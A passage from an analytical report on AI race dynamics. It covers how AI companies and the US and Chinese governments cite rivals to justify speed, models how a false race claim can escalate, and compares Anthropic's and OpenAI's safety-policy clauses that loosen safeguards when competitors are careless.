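The launches don't clearly contradict the calls for a slowdown. Amodei and Altman had called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Forlini and Nolan noted that none of the three was a frontier model, meaning a major step up in capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 was its first release since the essay, and said that the model had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing to date and evaluation by outside groups. So neither company advanced the frontier that day by the capability test. Whether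 they did by the effect-based test depends on whether cheaper models make competitors hurry, and it is too soon to know.

### Where the chain begins

Each of these companies can point to something a rival did first. Google's managers were reacting to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's to a rumour about Claude. Anthropic explained in *Core views* that it began deploying Claude in March 2023 because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. ChatGPT was a good part of that state of the art, so OpenAI may have released ChatGPT early because of Claude, and its release may in turn have affected when Anthropic released Claude.

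Someone at OpenAI could begin the story still earlier, in late 2020, when Amodei and several colleagues left the company to found Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to Daily Sabah's copy of the investigation. Anthropic's founders might answer that Altman's approach made them leave. There is no agreed starting point, and each speaker tends to begin just before their own company reacts.

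Later, Anthropic and OpenAI each appear to have responded to the other. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own coding product, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. If outsiders can predict these responses, the companies can too, and they can plan their own in advance, which makes it even harder to tell which launch caused which.

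Executives have also tended to describe more pressure to their staff than to the public. Google's executives were cautious in public while the memo circulated, and Simo played down to reporters a situation that Altman had described to employees as critical. Something similar seems to have happened with the companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman had recently clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the requirements so quickly, and had reportedly told her to figure it out or hire other bankers and lawyers. After Anthropic's filing, Altman said on CNBC that he didn't want to rush. Another person told Reuters that the leadership had since agreed on timing.

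Each audience needs to hear something different, so a difference between the two accounts doesn't prove that either is false. The accounts also don't always differ in this way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

### The commercial pressure

The companies have good evidence that the pressure on them is real. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Google earned most of its money from a search business that a better chatbot might have replaced. One Google executive described the company's efforts in December 2022 as make or break. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who now runs a competing start-up, said that if Google gives people the perfect answer, they won't click on any ads.

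OpenAI had at least as much to worry about in December 2025. According to Goldman, the company was losing money, was counting on raising another $100 billion, and expected nearly $10 billion from ChatGPT that year. Dozens of its top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief. Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini in October, compared with the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. Kahn noted that, by some measures, Anthropic already had a larger share of the business market than OpenAI. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's growth had so demoralised some OpenAI employees that the company's revenue chief wrote to reassure them, arguing that Anthropic's figures were inflated.

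This is enough to explain why managers hurried, and they probably didn't invent the threat in most of these cases. It is weaker evidence that they had no acceptable alternative. Google released its chatbot months after OpenAI and then faced a backlash over inaccurate images and text from its first Gemini model, but it recovered well enough to alarm OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, at what Amodei called great commercial cost, and spent about three years catching up. These cases show that a lab could launch a few months late and recover, and OpenAI is reported to have gained about that much time by hurrying ChatGPT. They don't show that a lab could have ignored its rivals altogether, because both companies kept competing in the meantime.

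## How the United States and China cite each other

American AI companies cite China as well as each other, often when they want something from their own government. A claim about China has the same parts as a claim about a competitor's launch: China did something, the United States sped up in response, and the United States had no acceptable alternative. The trigger is usually vaguer, though, because few speakers point to a dated Chinese action. Most point to China's ambitions or to what it may soon be able to do, so the response they describe is pre-emptive, like OpenAI's reported rush to beat a rumoured chatbot.

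### What Americans asked for while citing China

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Much of the article comes from *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a study by Lu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the 2018 paper on race narratives. Hashim edits Transformer, and Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's China policy.

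Lu recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Altman's claim was unusually specific about what China had done, and the officials could check it against their own intelligence. One of them later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Lu reports no evidence that the project existed, though Altman may have believed it did.

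Later speakers asked for many different things while citing China. These are some of the cases that Lu describes:

| When | Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt | Five times the Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment |
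| Early 2020s | Palantir and Scale AI, both military contractors | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | The defeat of California's AI safety bill |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy |
| 2024–25 | Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China |
| 2025 | Nvidia, which sells the chips | Looser controls on chip exports |
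| 2025 | American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

Anthropic and Nvidia both pointed to the US rivalry with China but asked for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that China must not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If China's progress really left the United States only one acceptable course, people who take that progress seriously should roughly agree on what it is. The companies' disagreement doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary.

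Several speakers also stood to gain financially. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but the Pentagon would also have spent more if the Chinese threat were real, and Lu grants that some advocates are sincere.

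In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Lu describes as the first American proposal to make AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website on which campaigners warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The warning assumed that Chinese developers faced no similar burden. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators drafted rules and worked through the first approvals. Companies in China still have to run a series of tests and submit the results. Most of this work concerns political content, so it differs a good deal from the testing California proposed, but it takes many hours of staff time.

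Opponents of regulation have also cited China's rules as an example to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes one speaker in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Senators could hear this argument alongside the claim that rules would hand the lead to a less restrained China.

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Lu's account, in every policy proposal, including those for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in China's 2017 AI plan. Google asked for federal law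 to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage might force American developers to move overseas.

On Olsaretti's condition, an actor is forced only if it acts because it lacks alternatives. Looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money even if China had no AI industry, so OpenAI would presumably have wanted them anyway. China may be an additional reason, and it may be the one that persuades an official, but it seems unlikely to have prompted the request.

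The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, and opened it by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state regulation and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the military. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote a plainer statement by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth compared two risks and accepted one, rather than claiming to have no choice, so it makes sense to ask him how large he thinks each risk is.

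The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had constrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 could hardly have caused the decision.

Biden administration officials also worried about China. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI turned around 2021 and 2022 into a concern that China would reach AGI first. In October 2022 the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. By January 2025 senior officials were telling Axios reporters on background that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. These officials had no product to sell, and they were franker on background than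 in public, which makes it more likely that they believed what they said.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that it is a mistake to believe China is locked in a race with the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He can still accept that the two countries compete over chips, customers and military technology.

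Lu gives most of the evidence that the Chinese government isn't racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American view that larger language models lead to AGI, and some think that a system must first learn to act in the physical world.

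*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the actual race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. This fits the record of code reds and hurried launches. If so, American companies have been asking for freedom from regulation to beat a foreign rival while they were racing each other.

Most of this evidence concerns what the Chinese government has published, and a government racing in secret wouldn't say so in an industrial strategy. Abiri points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer its intentions from public messages and changes in the rules. The evidence on money and computing power is better, because large data centres are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues say they don't yet see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race in AI, but Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the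 United States for security reasons.

Chinese leaders talk about strategy as well as factories. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI "a strategic technology" in 2025. The computer scientist Gao Wen has written in the *People's Daily* that AI is a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. A Chinese reader who knew only these quotations would probably think there was an AI race.

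The Chinese government's strategy does not include the aim of building AGI, but Lu acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. According to ChinaTalk, a co-founder of Zhipu told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. Mythos had alarmed Washington because it could break into computer systems. The co-founder had a product to promote, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, also expected a Chinese equivalent by February 2027.

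Chinese companies' models have also improved. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, the first Chinese model to do so. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the writer Aqib Zakaria said K3 had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling further ahead. A single coding leaderboard can't show that K3 was the better model overall. American companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain the labs' progress, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations in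 their published papers.

An American official could reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh that China's abilities matter more than its intentions. If a Chinese company releases a model that can hack into power stations, American power stations are at risk whether or not Beijing ever wanted superintelligence. This seems right, and it's the official's best argument, but it supports defending power stations, or perhaps limiting chip exports, more directly than it supports building American models faster. The case for building faster also depends on the belief that being ahead protects a country for long enough to matter.

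### Giving up regulation for speed

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls giving up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a security contest and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. The policy depends on three assumptions, and he thinks each is false.

The first assumption is that going faster gives a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson explain that leads might shrink because companies publish research and lose staff to each other, and because a release can show competitors that an approach works. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later.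 Arbel and Tokson add that an AI race has no finish line like the Moon landing. American officials don't agree on one. Some Biden officials wanted to reach AGI first, while Sacks has defined winning as the world running on American technology.

The assumption that regulation slows companies down is harder to judge. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation, and says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, and exhaust rules may affect car makers quite differently from how testing rules affect AI labs. In 2023, Chinese companies did hold back models while they waited for approval. Some rules do delay companies, and a defender of regulation can admit this and argue that the delay is worthwhile.

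The last assumption is that the faster country ends up safer. Abiri replies that without oversight the same models help propagandists in the near term and later help people who want biological weapons. In the long term, countries would race to deploy systems that nobody can control. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", because each country drops its safeguards and all of them are exposed.

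The argument about short-lived leads can also be turned against Abiri. If a lead disappears within months, a country gains little by relaxing its rules, but it also loses its lead sooner if it slows down. Someone who fears even a brief period of Chinese superiority could accept all of his figures and still want to hurry. Arbel and Tokson note that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. They also consider whether AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes a large one, but doubt it because returns usually diminish. Whether to hurry therefore depends a lot on how likely such self-improvement is.

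### How Beijing cites Washington

Chinese officials, in turn, say that US attempts to stop China's development forced it to become self-reliant. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. In April 2025, Xi urged the Politburo to master high-end chips and basic software, in a session that also stressed self-reliance.

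China's claim that it was forced to respond has a much clearer trigger than most American ones, since the export controls of October 2022 are public law and American officials were open about wanting them to slow China down. Chinese companies felt the effect. At a Johns Hopkins University debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the policy researcher Lindsay Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". She used the quote to argue that the controls work, but a Chinese official could use it to argue that China had to build its own chips.

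The US chip controls are a less convincing explanation for the origin of China's AI ambitions, since China's 2017 plan came five years before them and Xi called on officials to seize the high ground in AI in 2018. China would probably have wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did, as most large countries would. The controls more plausibly changed how urgently China pursued its aims, and in what order. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have pushed Chinese developers to innovate as to have held them back.

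The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which covers a Stanford study, reports that Chinese developers concentrated on models that need less computing power. These include mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The article describes this focus as a direct response to US export controls. Developers elsewhere also use the design to save money, so the controls may better explain why Chinese developers emphasized it than why they adopted it. Chinese companies also put pressure on each other. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until the success of rivals' open models pushed the company to release its own in June 2025.

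Beijing's claim also has a domestic use. Abiri describes how Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in July 2023. They dropped a general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the demand that models respect "core socialist values". He reads the change as a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, and the regulators may instead have listened to companies that found the draft unworkable.

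*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese state media portray American technology controls as an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain". They interpret American calls for caution in a similar way. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, *China Daily* described his proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

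*China Daily*'s remark about profit is a guess at a motive, like the intelligence official's remark about Altman's sales pitch. Amodei's company could well benefit from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. The suspicion of containment is better founded, because Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible, and China would be the slower party under his plan.

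### How large a lead would be enough

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. By 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies could slow down, but by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down "by more than this amount", he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

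If American labs were eight months ahead, they could spend six months on extra testing and still lead by two months, but spending ten would put them two months behind. This argument is more precise than a claim of having no choice, because it allows some delay and sets a limit on it. But it assumes that China's speed stays fixed. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American releases, a slower United States would slow them too, and American labs could delay for more than eight months without falling behind.

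Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, replied that nobody will say how large the lead has to be. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should tighten its export controls and stop distillation so that it could be further ahead and more comfortable with slowing down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough and got no clear answer. She inferred from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She also quotes Amodei, who wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to gain breathing room.

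Amodei has a partial defence. His first statement requires no minimum lead, since labs with any lead at all could slow down by a little less than that amount. A careful planner would also want a safety margin, because nobody knows the exact size of the lead. But a company that has to maximise its lead, rather than just keep a margin, can never give any of it up. Qian's list of ways to widen the lead includes pushing American AI forward, even by having AI systems improve themselves. If labs speed up by three months so that they can later slow down by three months, they gain no time, and rivals may have sped up in the meantime.

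The size of the lead also depends on the measure used. Qian relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and shows China well short of catching up, while K3 briefly led on frontend coding. Either measure could mislead about the frontier, because both compare models that outsiders can use and reveal little about those that companies keep in-house. Anyone who wants to base policy on the lead would have to choose a measure beforehand, or people could pick whichever test gave the answer they wanted.

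Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have trailed in various evaluations for the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up. She attributes this to six "but China" claims, whose proponents mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and individual examples for the overall situation. Three of the claims concern inputs to AI development, and she asks whether each matters for a slowdown.

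- **Talent.** The claim is that China has huge numbers of science graduates and that famous researchers are returning from America. Qian answers that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a mass return. They say less about researchers whom China trains at home, and the argument that Qian is answering also cites DeepSeek's success as a sign that China can do this.
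- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, that China has less per person, and that it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn more power into computing. The point about chips is the strong one. Electricity per person hardly matters, because a government can send power to data centres first. Arbel and Tokson expect power and industrial capacity to become bottlenecks eventually, so Qian's answer is safer for a slowdown of a few months than for one of several years.
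- **Data.** The claim is that China's surveillance and control of the internet give it more data for training. Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders' crawlers away, so labs in both countries pre-train on much the same text. She also cites an estimate by the analysts at SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's would rise from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is at an early stage.

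The other three claims, which concern the use of AI, are that China is ahead, or soon will be, in commercialisation, in the use of its open-weight models and in diffusion, which means getting AI into ordinary businesses and services. People who make these claims say that America's only advantage is at the frontier, and that a slowdown would remove it.

China is strong in open-weight models. According to Stanford figures reported by The Decoder, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. But a lab that delays training its next model can keep selling its current one, and hospitals and factories can keep learning to use it. Americans who worry that China is putting AI to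 use faster could slow down at the frontier and put more effort into adoption.

### How a false claim can start a race

Suppose two governments, C and D, each decide whether to hold back or race for superintelligence. Each would most like both to hold back, because racing raises the risk that somebody loses control of it. Either government would score 10 if both hold back, 7 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If C thinks the probability that D will race is *p*, its expected score is 10(1 − *p*) if it holds back and 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p* if it races. Holding back is better as long as *p* is below three-sevenths, or about 43%.

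Two governments, C and D, each start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other is racing. Holding back has an expected payoff of 8 and racing has 6.4, so both hold back. Then a lobbyist persuades C of the false claim that D is probably racing. C raises its estimate to 60%, which changes the expected payoffs to 4 for holding back and 5.2 for racing, so C starts to race. D has not been lobbied, but it sees C racing and races too, which makes the lobbyist's claim true. Each ends up with a payoff of 4 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back.

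Scholars of international relations call the second half of this story a security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both become less secure. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create the dilemma, and call such talk a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues similarly say that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold.

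The result depends on the scores. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each government would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the lobbyist would make no difference. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will be able to control it and will dominate the world in effect give racing alone a very high score. Rendall and colleagues give it a low one, because they think a country that wins by neglecting safety may lose control along with everyone else. Much of the disagreement about the race is about this score, and better information about China's intentions wouldn't settle it.

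Calling the race a fiction is also risky if Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong. If D is racing and somebody persuades C that it isn't, C holds back and scores 0. But even 43% is far less certain than American politicians usually sound when they talk about the race.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's escalating response as a "snowball effect", and expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Samm Sacks, a researcher, was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published the Action Plan. She told Lu that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests how claims of being forced to respond could spread, by weakening the people in each country who would prefer to hold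 back.

There is much less evidence that this has led to a full race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do. If China began a crash programme next year, it would be hard to tell why. People who believe in the race would say that Beijing had intended it since 2017, while critics would say that American policy had provoked it. The two governments plan to begin a dialogue on AI in November 2026, though Schaefer expects them to struggle because they start from such different premises.

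## Company safety commitments that depend on rivals

Companies usually say that a rival left them no choice after they have already hurried. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written this justification into their safety policies, in clauses that state in advance what they may relax, or need not delay, if a competitor is careless. Unlike a remark to a reporter, such a clause lets outsiders read the conditions beforehand and later ask whether the company met them. Whether they can find out depends on what triggers the clause, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what the company must publish, and how far its safeguards may fall.

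### Anthropic's 2023 rule and its exceptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, borrowing the scheme from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model needed safeguards that the company didn't yet have.

To place a model on such a scale, a company has to judge how much danger the model adds compared with some baseline. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models because including them could start a race to the bottom.

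Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker with only a search engine has a 1% chance of making a working biological weapon, and that lab B's new model would raise this to 3%. Lab A already sells an equally helpful model with weak safeguards. B's model triples the danger compared with the search engine, but it adds almost nothing in a world that already has A's model. This smaller increase is its marginal risk. B would be right to say that withholding its model wouldn't protect anybody. But if labs A, B and C all sell such models, each can truthfully say the same about its own, although together they have tripled the danger.

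In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself an exception. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. A competitor's early product launch would fall far short of such an emergency. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

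By May 2025 the exception was much wider. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

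Because the wording covers rivals who are only about to cross the threshold, a lab that goes first can argue that the danger already exists, which it normally couldn't, as long as it believes somebody else is close.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has stricter conditions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

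If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

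OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework also covers one that develops it without releasing it. In practice, a release is the more likely trigger, because it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm a competitor's safeguards on a model that nobody outside can use.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee decides and can do so without the group. OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. The rival has no say in it, though it could dispute OpenAI's public account of its safeguards.

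The condition about overall risk is less demanding than it looks, because the more dangerous the rival's system is, the less risk OpenAI's own would add. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition most easily when the danger was already greatest. The minimum level of safeguards also depends on the rival. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

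OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions: its advisory group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement at that stage, so a careless competitor could in principle lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause.

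OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the European Union's AI Act, commits the company to keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

### Version 3.0 and the significant lead

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but writes that it can't commit to following them alone.

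Anthropic calls the reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic made this claim of forced response in advance, writing that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

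Anthropic still promises to delay in certain cases involving "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 these were roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the speed of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do so but won't necessarily delay.

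This leaves out the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which a careless rival is about as advanced as Anthropic. The company has not promised any delay in that situation.

In 2023 Anthropic could tell whether it had to pause without knowing anything about its rivals. Under version 3.0 it needs clear evidence that they are behind, which will often be missing because developers keep their best models in-house. Anthropic admits that it will frequently lack the information and have to use its judgement. It also gives no figure for what counts as a significant lead. A rival might be able to get Anthropic to stop delaying just by announcing, truthfully or not, that it had a comparable model in training.

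| Policy | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must publish | How far safeguards may fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic's board, with governments consulted | Its case for loosening, as far as possible | No stated limit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | An acknowledgement of the change, with information on its safeguards | To just above the rival's level |
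| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that has crossed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic's board | An acknowledgement of the overall risk | No stated limit |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The loss of a significant lead, which ends a promised delay | Anthropic, by its own judgement | A risk report every three to six months | To the company's own plan |

Anthropic's version 3.0 is firmer than OpenAI's clause in one respect. Anthropic's plan includes keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever other companies do. Those protections include security measures for its models and filters that block dangerous requests. For the most advanced models, though, the plan consists largely of research projects, monitoring and reports, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee how safe such models will be.

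### The critics, and the later versions

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the institute GovAI, identifies the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky advocated the rewrite partly because he thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

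Mowshowitz's objection is about trust. He lists a promise not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and notes that Karnofsky joined after the company made them. People who took a job at Anthropic or formed an opinion of it because of the 2023 promise may reasonably wonder which of its current goals will remain after the next revision. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when it has a strong incentive to continue, and competition is the main source of that incentive.

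Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that readers of version 2.2 could see that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival. Changing a rule in advance is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it in a crisis. But the company could have kept the promise and waited for the trigger, or written an exception as narrow as the one of 2023. Its argument also assumes that Anthropic is one of the more careful developers, and every developer is inclined to believe that about itself.

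Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, with its promises about rivals unchanged. In April the company had added, in what it called a clarification, that those promises don't prevent it from pausing in other circumstances and that it would strongly consider doing so. If the marginal-risk argument, that rivals' models make Anthropic's own less important, plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy, must both approve. This limits Anthropic's use of the argument, whereas OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive accept it alone unless the board intervenes.

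The July revision narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic would not treat its threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were declining. It reasoned that the trend might then continue. Its models could therefore be responsible for much of the progress that keeps AI on trend without triggering its promises to delay.

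### Offers to slow down together

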